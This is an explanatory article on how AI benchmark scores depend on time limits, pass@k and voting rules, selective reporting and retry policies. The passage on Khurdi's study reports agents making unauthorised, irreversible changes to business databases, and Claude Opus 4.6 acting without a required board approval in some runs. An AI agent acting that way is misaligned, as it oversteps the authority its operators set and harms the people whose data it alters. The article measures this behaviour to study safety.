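*SciExam for ENSO* (2026), in which agents build climate models, gives each agent six hours. While the agent develops its model, the clock stops if the provider reports that the account has used up its quota and gives a reset time. This can happen up to 12 times. The clock also stops for up to ten minutes for each temporary service failure, but it keeps running after a rate-limit error with no stated reset time. The pauses cannot exceed six hours in total, and no run can last longer than 18 hours.

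*Realtime-Bench* (2026) goes further and replaces seconds with tokens. It tests models on problems where the surroundings keep changing while the model works out its next action. On its token clock, the delay before an action takes effect is

$$\Delta t = \frac{n}{Bf}$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens the model generates before acting, $f$ is the number of frames per simulated second, and $B$ is the number of tokens that correspond to the interval between frames. With 50 tokens per interval and two frames per second, a model that writes 300 tokens acts three simulated seconds late, however busy the server is. The test also has a paused clock, which stops completely while the model generates.

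| Clock | Waiting after a rate limit | A slow server | A longer response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clock | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Inspect's working limit | Usually left out | Counts | Counts |
| *SciExam for ENSO* | Left out if the provider gives a reset time, up to a cap | Counts | Counts |
| Token clock | Left out | Left out | Counts |
| Paused clock | Left out | Left out | Left out |

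Counting tokens is the fairest of these methods to a model on a busy server, but it treats all models as if they generated tokens at the same speed. A large model that takes twice as long per token as a small one gets no penalty, although a user would notice the difference. Counting tokens also leaves out the time taken by any programs the agent runs.

### Work left behind at the deadline

An agent that runs out of time may already have done the job. It might have been checking its work, or trying to improve a usable version it had already saved. Buchanan and colleagues graded whatever timed-out agents had left in the container, and 11.8% of those attempts passed. If 30% of the attempts in a run time out and pass at that rate, grading them adds about 3.5 percentage points to the score compared with failing them all.

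Tests differ on whether a timeout counts as the agent's failure. *CLOSER-Bench* (2026), a test of hardware design, keeps a timed-out attempt if the agent leaves a patch that the software can score, and reports that it timed out. *TML-Bench* marks a late run as a timeout even if the agent has produced a file of predictions. *SpecPath* (2026) also counts timeouts as the agent's failures, and acknowledges that this can fail a nearly complete patch. It excludes attempts lost to faults in the provider's service or the test software, and reports how many there were.

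Grading an agent's unfinished work can reveal errors that a single "timeout" label would hide. The instructions for classifying failures in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a collection of agent tests in a shared format, require the classifier to record both problems when an agent runs out of time and has also made an error that would have failed the task anyway. Signs of a timeout include an error message that names one, a running time within about 5% of the limit, and a last message that breaks off in the middle of an action.

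### Terminal-Bench's eight-hour limit

The Terminal-Bench team first dealt with tight limits task by task, raising them in version 2.1 so that each affected task's known solution and grading code had at least 1.5 times the resources they needed. This guarantees that one correct approach fits within the limits, but an agent might choose a slower one that is just as valid.

The problem returned in version 3.0, which had 74 new and harder tasks. Justin Bauer, who reviewed tasks for the test, writes in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026) that agents failed some of them because the budget was too small, not because they lacked the ability. Reviewers saw this only when they looked at the agents' behaviour across the whole set of tasks.

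For version 4.0, the team applied Anthropic's method. Segato ran the calibration, giving the tasks far more resources than they were likely to need so that the team could find lower settings that did not affect the scores. According to Terminal-Bench, every task now has the same eight-hour time limit, which the leading models rarely or never reach. The release also raised processor and memory limits, fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, leaving 66. Snorkel AI reports that version 4.1 keeps the same 66 tasks.

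The long limit removes most of the provider's influence on the score, since slow responses are unlikely to use up eight hours. But an agent that solves a task in 20 minutes gets the same credit as one that takes seven hours, so anyone who cares about speed has to look at running times separately. Long limits can also require a lot of container time. Five attempts at each of 66 tasks would take 2,640 hours if every attempt ran to the limit.

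Most of the errors that remain in version 4.0 are refusals and responses that exceed the limit on output tokens. The team removed two tasks because of refusals. Claude Sonnet 5 was an exception and still sometimes ran out of time. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and often had trouble staying within its output limit. The team had not turned on a setting that allows 128,000 output tokens and says that doing so might have helped. Some of Sonnet 5's failures may therefore be due to the test's configuration.

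## Which response counts?

An evaluator who reruns a test has several valid responses to each item and needs a rule for turning them into one score. The table applies five common rules to a single item with two possible answers. One model has a 60% chance of being right on each attempt, and a weaker model has a 40% chance. Each makes three independent attempts.

| Rule | Question it answers | 60% model | 40% model |
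|---|---|---|---|
| First response | How often does a single attempt succeed? | 60% | 40% |
| Average of all three | The same, with less noise | 60% | 40% |
| Best of three (pass@3) | How often does at least one attempt succeed? | 93.6% | 78.4% |
| Majority answer | How often is the most common answer right? | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| All three (pass^3) | How often does every attempt succeed? | 21.6% | 6.4% |

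The 60% model has a 0.4³, or 6.4%, chance of failing three times in a row, so it passes under best of three 93.6% of the time. It passes under the majority rule if exactly two attempts are right (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2%) or if all three are (0.6³ = 21.6%).

The first response's score and the average score over several responses both estimate pass@1. Averaging three attempts cuts the standard deviation of the item's score from 49 points to 28, so evaluators who can run repeats usually average them. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* uses pass@1 for most tests, pooled over all repeats.

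### When voting helps

Voting raises the stronger model's score in the table by 4.8 points and lowers the weaker model's by the same amount, because it makes a model's most common answer more likely to be the one scored, whether or not that answer is right. More attempts magnify the effect. With 64 attempts and ties broken at random, the correct answer would win the vote about 95% of the time for the 60% model and about 5% of the time for the 40% model.

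The dividing line is at 50% only because the item has two possible answers. With more possible answers, voting helps as long as the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. For example, if a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time, it gets at least two right answers in three attempts 35.2% of the time. In another 28.8% of cases, it gives one right answer and two different wrong ones, and a random choice among the three is right a third of the time. That adds 9.6 points, for a total of 44.8%, compared with 40% for a single attempt.

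A user can take a vote without knowing the right answer, whereas picking the best of three responses requires some way to recognise the best one. But voting needs answers that software can match, such as numbers or option letters, because two essays or programs will rarely be identical.

### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

In practice the evaluator doesn't know that the model has a 60% chance. The log shows only that *c* of *n* attempts were correct. An obvious method is to treat *c/n* as the true chance and calculate 1 − (1 − *c/n*)<sup>k</sup>, but *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen and colleagues, 2021) showed that this consistently underestimates pass@k. The paper's alternative is now standard, and Bjarnason and colleagues use it alongside the equivalent for pass^k. For a single item, the two estimators are

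$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The symbol $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. The first fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures, and the second is the share that contain only successes. If six of ten attempts succeeded and *k* is 3, there are 120 ways to choose three attempts. Four of them contain only failures and 20 contain only successes, so pass@3 is 116/120, or 96.7%, and pass^3 is 20/120, or 16.7%.

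The obvious method gives 93.6% and 21.6% for the same log, which are the true values if the model's chance of success is 60%. But ten attempts by that model won't always produce six successes. Over many sets of ten attempts, the obvious method would average 90.7% for pass@3 and 25.9% for pass^3, while the standard estimators would average exactly 93.6% and 21.6%. The obvious method in effect draws three attempts from the log with replacement, so it can pick the same attempt more than once, which makes the three draws more alike than three new attempts would be.

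The error shrinks as *n* grows, but Chen and colleagues found that it doesn't disappear even when *n* is more than five times *k*. With the obvious method, a model's pass@k can therefore seem to improve just because the evaluator collected more samples.

According to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), the standard pass@k estimator requires independent attempts and a number of attempts, *n*, that is reasonably large relative to *k*. The size of *n* matters for pass^k too. With exactly five attempts, the pass^5 estimate for an item is 100% if all five succeed and zero otherwise, so four successes count the same as none. With ten attempts, nine successes give an estimate of 50% and eight give 22%. Artificial Analysis uses pass^5 with five repeats for its AA-AnalystAgent test, which has 80 data analysis tasks. Averaging over the tasks still gives an unbiased score, but the estimate for any one task is crude.

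*Beyond Pass@k* is mainly about a different mistake, which is to use *n* for the number of test cases that one program has to pass. If a program passes nine of its ten test cases and *k* = 2, the formula gives 100% because every pair of test cases includes at least one pass, even though the program is incorrect and the model has made only one attempt.

### From one item to a whole test

Evaluators calculate pass@k and pass^k for each item and average over the items. They can't work out either figure from the overall pass@1, because both depend on how difficulty varies across items. Bjarnason and colleagues report all three measures for two of their coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. The table compares their results with what the same pass@1 would imply if every task were equally hard.

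| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5, measured | pass@5, equal difficulty | pass^5, measured | pass^5, equal difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 87.9% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 99.4% | 49.1% | 10.3% |

The gap between pass@5 and pass^5 is much narrower than it would be if all tasks were equally difficult, because each agent almost always solves some tasks and almost never solves others. On a whole test, tasks that the agent never solves keep pass@k below 100%, and tasks that it always solves keep pass^k above zero. Anthropic writes in its guide to agent evaluations that by *k* = 10, pass@k approaches 100% and pass^k falls to 0%, but that describes a single task with a middling chance of success.

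The choice of rule can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one model has a 60% chance of getting any item right on each attempt, while another always gets the same 55% of items right and never gets the rest. The first model leads by 60% to 55% on pass@1 and by 93.6% to 55% on pass@3, but trails by 21.6% to 55% on pass^3.

### Choosing after seeing the results

Each of the five rules measures what it is supposed to if the evaluator chooses it in advance and applies it to every item. The measurement becomes unreliable when the results influence which responses the evaluator keeps.

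Suppose a tester records every right answer but presses "regenerate" after a wrong one. If the model has a 60% chance of answering an item correctly, up to four extra tries raise its expected score on that item to 99%. The spreadsheet still has one answer per item, so it looks like a first-response test even though the score is pass@5. If the tester gives one of two equally good models one extra try on each item it gets wrong, and gives the other none, the favoured model's expected score on such items will be 84%, compared with 60% for the other.

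The bias comes from making the second request depend on the first answer. A tester who always regenerated once and always recorded the second answer would still expect a score of 60%. A tester without an answer key can also introduce the bias by regenerating responses that look odd, if odd-looking responses are wrong more often than others.

The same thing can happen with whole runs. If an evaluator completes five runs and publishes only the best, the published score will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations too high. The figures below assume that scores are normally distributed. The last column uses a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the median in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues.

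| Runs completed | Average excess of the best run | Excess in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 standard deviations | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.16 standard deviations | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 standard deviations | 2.3 |
| 20 | 1.87 standard deviations | 2.8 |

Individual cases vary around these averages. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym averaged 23.9% over ten runs at its recommended temperature, but its best run scored 26.4%, so publishing only that run would have overstated its average by 2.5 points. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the best of ten runs was only one point above the average of 31.4%.

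"Best of five" can therefore mean the best of five complete runs or the best of five attempts at each task. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, the best of five complete runs would be expected to score about 36%, which overstates pass@1 by a point or two. Counting a task as solved if any of its five attempts succeeds gives 52.9%. Readers will misunderstand that figure unless the evaluator labels it as pass@5.

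Trying several prompts or settings on a test and reporting the best score introduces the same bias, even if each is run only once. Some of the best configuration's lead may be real, but part of it is usually luck. The evaluator can remove that luck from the score by running that configuration again and publishing only the new result.

### The dispute over Grok 3

A disagreement about selection rules became public in February 2025, when the AI company xAI released its model Grok 3. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reported a score of 93.3% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition whose problems had come out a week earlier, and attributed the score to "our highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)". Cons@64, short for consensus at 64, means the model answers each problem 64 times and its most common answer counts.

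Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* reports that an OpenAI employee objected that people were comparing these scores with a single-attempt score for OpenAI's o3-mini (high).

| Model | Single attempt | Most common of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini (high) | 86.6% | – |

Both Grok models appeared to beat o3-mini with voting but were behind it on single attempts. The smaller Grok model also did better than the larger one with one attempt and worse with 64. The single-attempt comparison isn't conclusive either. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so Grok 3 mini's deficit of 4.6 points is less than a problem and a half. Chance could explain this gap unless both scores were averages over many attempts.

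Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that the company had copied OpenAI's practice. Data Phoenix doubts that the two cases are comparable. OpenAI had compared o3-mini's score from a single attempt with its older model o1's score from a vote over 64 answers, and o3-mini still scored higher. In the Grok 3 comparison, by contrast, the extra attempts went to the models that won.

The 93.3% is a legitimate estimate of how well a system can do on these problems if it asks Grok 3 for 64 answers and takes a vote. Someone who asks once should expect something closer to 77.3%. As other participants in the dispute argued, a fair comparison must also account for how much computing each model is allowed. Even two single-attempt scores can involve very different amounts of computing if one model reasons for much longer.

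### ARC Prize's rules

ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation, publishes a series of tests based on puzzles that people find relatively easy. In the first two, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test taker must infer the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other and apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the foundation's competition, states that test takers get two attempts at each new grid. ARC-AGI-2 also allows two attempts.

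ARC Prize (2025) gives two reasons for allowing two attempts in ARC-AGI-2. Some tasks are deliberately ambiguous, so a test taker may need a second guess to find the intended rule. The second attempt also provides some protection against mistakes in the dataset. ARC Prize also gave people two attempts, and kept only tasks that at least two people had solved within that limit.

This is a pass@2 score, but it may differ from the score for two independent samples. A system can use its second guess to try a different reading of the puzzle, which is more useful than an independent sample that may repeat the first answer.

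The human results for ARC-AGI-2 also depend on a selection rule. The foundation reports 100% for the human panel, meaning each task was solved by at least two people. Individual panel members averaged 60%. A model that scores 80% is therefore below the panel's combined score but above the average member's.

The two attempts take place within one run. ARC Prize's testing policy for its verified leaderboard reads: "A single run is used, we do not average scores across runs." This prevents the foundation from choosing the best of several runs, but it leaves all the noise of a single run in the score. The foundation tests leading models on a set of 120 ARC-AGI-2 tasks, so a model that solves about half of them could have a standard deviation of up to 4.6 percentage points between runs.

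ARC-AGI-3, the version released in March 2026, consists of small games with several levels and no instructions. It has no fixed number of attempts. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, a completed level earns

$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{\text{actions in the human baseline}}{\text{actions taken by the model}}\right)^2$$

subject to a cap for models that beat the baseline. If the human baseline is 10 actions and the model needs 20, because it spends 10 on a wrong idea, it gets 25% for the level. Trying again is allowed, but each extra move lowers the score. A retry that doesn't change the game is free. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, sets a limit of five times the human action count per level. A model that finishes exactly at that limit gets 4%, so stopping it there changes the score very little.

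The foundation also tests some models in two harnesses and reports both results with labels. Simon Willison, who writes a blog about AI, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing long conversations and 62.7% with the standard one. Publishing only the higher figure would have been another way of choosing which result to count after seeing the results.

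### Who can use the best of k attempts?

Best-of-k sometimes measures what the evaluator needs to know, despite its reputation for inflating scores. A programmer with good automated tests can ask for five programs and keep one that passes, and a mathematician can do the same with a proof checker. For these users, failed attempts waste only time and money. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough, and pass^k for agents that have to be consistent, such as those that deal with customers. In its example, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time would complete three out of three attempts only about 42% of the time.

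The argument for best-of-k depends on the user having a reliable checker. If a model gets a hard item right 10% of the time, a user with three attempts and a perfect checker ends up with a right answer 27.1% of the time and otherwise knows that all three responses are wrong. If the checker accepts every right answer but also 10% of wrong ones, and the user keeps the first response it accepts, the user ends up with a right answer 24.7% of the time and a wrong one 22.2% of the time. Pass@3 is 27.1% in both cases, so it doesn't reflect that almost half of the answers the second checker accepts are wrong.

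Guessing inflates pass@5 on multiple-choice tests. A model that guesses at random among four options will be right at least once in five attempts 76% of the time, so a high score is weak evidence of ability. Pass@5 is more informative on tasks where a lucky guess is unlikely, such as writing a working program.

A very low pass@k can also be a sign of a faulty test. Anthropic advises that if a leading model fails a task in all of 100 attempts, the task is most likely broken, and the evaluator should check the instructions and the grader.

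Best-of-k also helps estimate what a determined misuser could achieve. Someone trying to break into a computer system can discard failed attempts and needs only one that works, so pass@1 can understate the danger. OpenAI reported such a score for GPT-6 Astra on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a compiled program does. Willison notes that the model scored 99.2% within four attempts. If the attempts were independent, the single-attempt score could be anywhere from about 70% to 99.2%, but the difference hardly matters for someone who can easily make four attempts.

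An evaluator concerned about harm that an agent might cause by itself has to ask whether every run is safe. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) ran nine models on 20 tasks in simulated business software, repeating each task 8 to 32 times. After every run, a program compared the database with its original state to find unauthorised changes that could not properly be undone. No model caused damage in every run of any task. In the first group of models, 13 combinations of model and task caused damage at least once. For these combinations, a single run showed no damage 80% of the time on average.

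The figure for a second group of models was 57.5%, but it comes from only five combinations, fewer than the study's plan required. Both figures exclude combinations where no damage appeared in the sample, so they miss some of the rarest failures.

In one task, the agent had to wait for a board's approval before making a change, and Claude Opus 4.6 went ahead without it in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a single test would miss the problem 84% of the time, and ten tests would all miss it about 18% of the time. Khurdi therefore reports safe^k, the probability that all *k* runs are free of damage, which is a safety version of pass^k.

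## When may a failed request be sent again?

Resending a request because the answer was wrong biases the score, but most evaluators allow a retry when the first request returned nothing they could grade. *HippoCamp* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents that search a person's files, states the rule as "we do not retry successful but incorrect answers". "Successful" here means only that the run ended in an answer the grader could read.

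The rule works well if requests fail equally often whether the answer would have been right or wrong. But a model can also cause failures itself, by writing malformed output or reasoning past the time limit, and retrying those requests can raise its score.

### Where evaluators draw the line

Yang and colleagues retry a query after an empty answer, a hard timeout, a tool failure that prevents the agent from accessing its files, or malformed output that the software cannot turn into a final answer. The agent restarts the query from the beginning with the same budget.

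*HEPToolBench 1.2*, the test of particle physics software, repeats calls that end in quota errors, server errors, timeouts, missing responses or crashes of the test program. Under its "clean-run policy", these failures count as invalid measurements, and a model enters the results only once it has a valid record for every task. A completed but malformed response, however, stays in the results as a failure.

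The two tests measure different things, which explains part of the disagreement. *HEPToolBench* tests whether models can write input that a program will accept. In the tasks that required the software's own syntax, 180 of 336 responses broke the output format, for example by adding prose or Markdown. Retrying them would have replaced more than half of the responses and hidden the weakness being tested. The format matters less when the question is about somebody's files. But an agent that produces an unreadable answer may also have failed to find the right file, and a retry lets it search again.

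*What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026), a study of what changes when a business switches commercial models, also counts malformed output as a failure. It argues that an unreadable reply is as useless to a program as a wrong one. *Mizan* (2026), a test of Iraqi Arabic and civic knowledge, retries empty responses but scores consistent refusals as failures.

| Source | Sends the request again after | Counts as a failure |
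|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Malformed or empty output, tool failure, hard timeout | Wrong answer |
| *HEPToolBench 1.2* | Quota or server error, timeout, missing response, crash of the test program | Malformed output, wrong answer |
| *What Aggregate Scores Miss* | Temporary API error | Malformed output, refusal, truncated response, wrong answer |
| *Mizan* | Temporary error, empty response | Refusal, wrong answer |

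A retry in *Mizan* also changes the test conditions by raising the token limit from 2,048 to 8,192. A request can be retried up to twice. The higher limit helps a model that used up the first limit on reasoning, but it means that some answers are produced under a limit four times as high as others. A model whose answer was cut off at the first limit after it had written some text does not get the higher limit.

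*UnpredictaBench* (2026), which tests whether models can produce random values that follow a given distribution, has one of the most generous retry rules. It discards malformed outputs, empty outputs, refusals and values outside the permitted range, and samples again up to five times. On prompts about real-world quantities, Llama-3.2-1B needed at least one retry on 68.6% of calls, while GPT-5.4 never needed one.

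The paper argues that these retries do not bias its measures, which use only valid samples. That is reasonable for formatting errors unrelated to the value. But if a model returns 7 when asked to roll a die, it has made an error that a test of randomness should detect, and the retry removes that error from the results.

### Showing the model its mistake

When a response is invalid, some harnesses include the error in a new request to the model. *MATHLIBPR* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) asked models whether proposed changes to Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics, were ready for its maintainers to accept. Each response had to be a review in JSON with a fixed set of fields. The harness retried a request up to three times after a temporary failure. If a response arrived in the wrong format, the harness could send up to two repair requests containing the invalid response and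 the validation error.

A repair request is a different prompt from the original because it includes information about the model's mistake. The model can change its answer as well as its formatting, so the resulting score measures the model and the repair loop together.

The coding agents in the same study, Codex and Claude Code, got no repair requests. At the stage with the most context, Codex gave valid output for 99.9% of the examples and Claude Code for 56.2%. Xie and colleagues do not report how many of Claude Code's failures a repair request could have fixed, but one of their examples is an almost complete review with a syntax error. Repair requests do not reliably fix invalid output. Goedel, a model specialised in formal proofs, had access to them and still gave valid output for only 13.5% of the examples at that stage.

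The content of the repair request may matter too. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) examined 1,101 repair requests. Of these, 354 (32%) mentioned only a JSON parsing error, although the JSON also broke another rule, usually a length limit. The parser had stopped at the Markdown code fence that the model put around its answer. A model could therefore remove the fence and fail again because of the length limit.

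Claude Haiku 4.5 received 350 of the 354 incomplete messages. All 24 cases that ran out of retries included at least one incomplete message. The study did not test whether fuller messages would have prevented those failures.

### How long to wait

An immediate retry is a poor response to an overloaded server, so software usually waits before resending a request, and waits longer after each failure. *How to handle rate limits*, a notebook from OpenAI, describes this method, called exponential backoff. Many versions add jitter, a random change to each wait, so that programs whose requests failed at the same time do not all retry at the same time.

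Ariel and Laban's harness sent each request up to six times. The wait between attempts started at 1 second and doubled each time, up to a cap of 120 seconds. Before jitter, the five waits were 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds, a total of 31 seconds, so they never reached the cap. That total is long enough for a brief burst of traffic to pass, but not for an outage of several hours.

The study lost six responses, and quick retries were not appropriate for any of them. Two failed because the account had run out of quota, and four because a machine lacked a piece of software. All six were in the same test condition, which left it with 33 responses for one affected model and 31 for the other, instead of 35 each.

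Retry software may not be able to recognise such cases from the error code alone. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, explains that an overloaded server, a short rate limit and a used-up allowance can all return the same code. The right waits are, respectively, a few seconds, about a minute, and until the allowance resets. Joshi's harness, Crewroom, waits between 0.5 and about 32 seconds. If the provider asks for a wait of more than about a minute, Crewroom treats the account as having reached its limit.

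UC San Diego's guide to its model API recommends retries after lost connections, rate limits and temporary server errors. It advises against retrying after codes such as 400 (faulty request) or 401 (failed login) unless the user has changed something. But in *HEPToolBench 1.2*, four calls to Sarvam-105B returned code 400 with no text, and the same prompts and settings later produced responses.

### Retries that the harness does not see

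A harness may retry more often than its author intended, because the library that connects it to the API often retries by itself. According to Mintlify's page on OpenAI's Python library, the library retries up to twice by default after connection errors, timeouts, rate limits and server errors. Its source code sets waits of 0.5 to 8 seconds and a timeout of ten minutes. Google's Python library retries up to four times by default, with waits of about 1 to 60 seconds, according to Google Cloud's *Retry strategy*. According to AWS's *Retries*, every client in the company's software kit retries temporary errors automatically.

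These hidden retries multiply the harness's own. If a harness sends a request up to six times through a library that makes two retries each time, a persistent failure produces 18 requests. Joshi found this in Crewroom, which made three attempts in each of six rounds. With a ten-minute timeout and two retries, a server that never responds would delay the harness for half an hour before the library reported an error.

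Some failures never trigger a retry. When a connection closed partway through a response, before a stop reason arrived, Crewroom stored the partial text as complete. An evaluation harness with the same fault would send the partial text to the grader as the model's answer.

A resent request usually produces a new response, even if the server had already finished the first one. UC San Diego warns that a retry can create a second response and a second charge. For text generation, its guide offers no idempotency key, a label that lets a server recognise a repeated request and return the earlier result. Without one, the model starts again from the prompt and makes new random draws.

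### Resending a request or restarting the attempt

When a model answers a single question, the whole attempt is one request. An agent may make a hundred requests in one attempt, so if one fails, the harness can either resend it and keep the earlier work or restart the attempt.

Restarts affect long attempts most. Suppose each request has a 0.5% chance of failing after all its retries. An attempt of 20 requests then has about a 10% chance of being interrupted, and an attempt of 100 requests has about a 39% chance. If an agent takes more steps in unsuccessful attempts, those attempts are also more likely to be restarted.

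In *SWE-Clar* (2026), coding agents build software from incomplete requirements, and the harness saves checkpoints to avoid full restarts. The agent resumes from the saved state, with at most five retries at the same checkpoint. If the evaluation itself fails, the harness evaluates the submitted software again without asking the agent to rewrite it. A low score does not trigger an automatic retry of finished work.

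### When retrying biases a score

Suppose a model's answer to an item would be right with probability $p$ if every response arrived. A right answer fails to arrive with probability $a$, and a wrong answer with probability $b$. Each request then has three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability | With p = 0.5, a = 0.02, b = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| A right answer arrives | $p(1-a)$ | 49% |
| A wrong answer arrives | $(1-p)(1-b)$ | 40% |
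| No answer arrives | $pa + (1-p)b$ | 11% |

If the harness retries until an answer arrives, the expected score is the share of right answers among those that arrive:

$$\text{score} = \frac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a) + (1-p)(1-b)}$$

If right and wrong answers go missing equally often ($a = b$), the two rates cancel out and the score is $p$. Retrying then removes the effect of the failures completely, which is the argument for doing it. If wrong answers go missing more often than right ones, the score is too high. In the example it is 0.49 / 0.89, or 55.1%, when it would be 50% if nothing went missing. Counting the failures as wrong gives 49%, which is much closer to 50%.

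Limiting the number of retries reduces the bias only slightly. In the next table, $p$ is 50% throughout, and the one-retry column counts any response still missing after the retry as wrong.

| Right answers lost (a) | Wrong answers lost (b) | Failures count as wrong | One retry | Unlimited retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 11% | 44.5% | 49.4% | 50.0% |
| 2% | 20% | 49.0% | 54.4% | 55.1% |
| 20% | 2% | 40.0% | 44.4% | 44.9% |
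| 0.1% | 1% | 50.0% | 50.2% | 50.2% |

The first three rows all lose 11% of responses, so the overall failure rate is not enough to tell whether retrying is safe. The last row has the same kind of imbalance as the second, but failures are so rare that the choice of rule hardly matters. If two models are equally good but only one loses responses as in the second row, the bias will make that model seem five points better.

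### Why wrong answers go missing more often

Some failures cannot depend on the model's answer. If a server rejects a request because of a rate limit, the model has not generated any tokens, so a right answer is as likely to be lost as a wrong one.

Timeouts and broken connections during generation, by contrast, are more likely to interrupt long responses. At 60 tokens per second, a ten-minute timeout cuts off every response of more than 36,000 tokens. If the model reasons longest when it is stuck, most of the lost responses would have been wrong. A retry gives the model another chance to produce a shorter response, which is more likely to be correct. Token limits have the same effect if the harness retries truncated responses.

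*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that certain models, especially reasoning models on difficult tasks, frequently used up their output limit, returned malformed answers or had failed API calls. The researchers typically reran these cases at least three times.

This shows that failures are concentrated on hard tasks, but not that retrying biases the score. If an item's right and wrong answers are equally likely to go missing, retrying until an answer arrives gives an unbiased score on that item, however hard it is. Ricci observed that models with many retries also tended to make more illegal moves and lose more matches, but this is a comparison between models and doesn't show whether a given model's wrong answers are more likely to go missing than its right ones.

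Khurdi's study of agents that damage business databases comes closer to a direct test. In one task, Mistral Small 24B had to reassign a limited set of customer cases. Nine of its 16 attempts ended in an error, and in all nine the model had already made unauthorised changes. It did damage in only one of the other seven. If the harness had replaced those nine attempts with new ones, the damage rate would probably have been nearer one in seven than the ten in 16 that Khurdi reports.

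DeepSeek-V3.2 had six errors on the same task, but none of those attempts did damage. It passed the other ten, so replacing the errors could have raised its success rate from 62.5% to nearly 100%. Whether that would have been fair depends on what caused the errors.

### Is a retry inside an attempt harmless?

After any error, the harness that Khurdi adapted restarted the whole attempt with a freshly loaded database, up to five times, and kept the last result. Khurdi calls this "hidden resampling" and switched it off.

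Khurdi kept a second mechanism, which tries each request to the model up to three times, and argues that it does not distort the measurement. The retries happen within one attempt, and the retry mechanism is part of the system under test, so each attempt is still one draw from that system. If all three tries fail, the log shows an error. Nothing selects the best of several attempts or combines their results.

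Khurdi adds two caveats. The software retries after any kind of error and draws a new sample each time, so the agent may take a different path than it would have without the failure. The log also does not record individual retries, so nobody can check how often this happened.

The argument is convincing if the goal is to learn how an agent will behave in a product that retries in the same way. But keeping a retry inside an attempt does not make $a$ equal to $b$. If a long, confused response times out and a short, clear one replaces it, the retry has helped the agent at that step. Khurdi capped each response at 4,096 tokens, which makes this unlikely. The argument does not apply to a test of single questions, where resending the request replaces the entire answer.

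### Inspect's retry and threshold settings

According to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, Inspect by default ends a run at the first error in any item. The evaluator can instead set an error threshold, have items retried automatically, or rerun the failed ones later.

| Setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| `fail_on_error=0.1` | The run fails if more than 10% of items have errors |
| `fail_on_error=5` | The run fails if more than five items have errors |
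| `fail_on_error=False` | Errors never make the run fail |
| `retry_on_error=3` | Inspect retries an item up to three times before it counts as an error |
| `eval-retry` | A new log keeps the completed items and reruns only the failed ones |

Retrying only the failed items can go on forever. If a few agent tasks hang and the evaluator stops the process, a retry in Inspect runs the same tasks again by default, and they may hang again. Inspect has an option to record unfinished items as errors instead. The evaluator can also limit how many items are recorded this way, so that an outage affecting most of a run is not mistaken for a few stuck tasks.

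UK AISI warns that retrying items can shift the results. In its example, an agent has a bug that only certain inputs trigger, so those items are retried more often, which may give them a higher chance of success. UK AISI advises evaluators to check afterwards that the results for retried items do not differ significantly from the rest.

That check can show that failures cluster on unusually easy or hard items, but it would miss the bias in the worked example. There, 55.1% of the answers that arrive are right, whether they arrive on the first request or the third. The retried and unretried items would therefore have the same score, which would be five points too high.

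### What to log

To detect this bias, an evaluator needs a record of the failed requests as well as the responses that replaced them. Inspect stores the original errors in the `error_retries` field. *HEPToolBench 1.2* keeps separate labels for invalid calls, repeated calls and completed responses that scored zero. *Mizan* logs every recovery, and *What Aggregate Scores Miss* reports the rate of API errors separately from accuracy.

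For each failed request, the log should include the item, the try number, the settings, the error code and message, the elapsed time, and any text received. It should also show whether the harness resent one request, sent a repair request or restarted the attempt. The simplest way to capture every retry is to turn off the library's automatic retries and let the harness handle them all.

The first requests alone then give limits on the true score. In the worked example, 49% of them returned a right answer and 11% returned nothing, so the true score is between 49%, if all the missing answers were wrong, and 60%, if all were right. The score after retries, 55.1%, is inside this range, but so is the true score of 50%. If only 0.5% of first requests had failed, the range would be half a point wide and the evaluator would have little reason to investigate further.

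If the range is wide, the evaluator can compare the lengths of the right and wrong answers that arrived. Longer wrong answers, together with many timeouts, suggest that $b$ is greater than $a$. The evaluator can test for inflation more directly by rerunning a sample of all the items, including those that had no failures, with a timeout long enough for almost every response to finish. If the score on the sampled items falls by more than chance would explain, the retries probably inflated the original score.

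## What should an item score when no usable answer ever arrives?

When an item still has no usable answer after the last retry, the evaluator can count it as wrong, drop it from the denominator, grade any partial work, or withhold the result for the whole test.

### OpenAI's 477 problems

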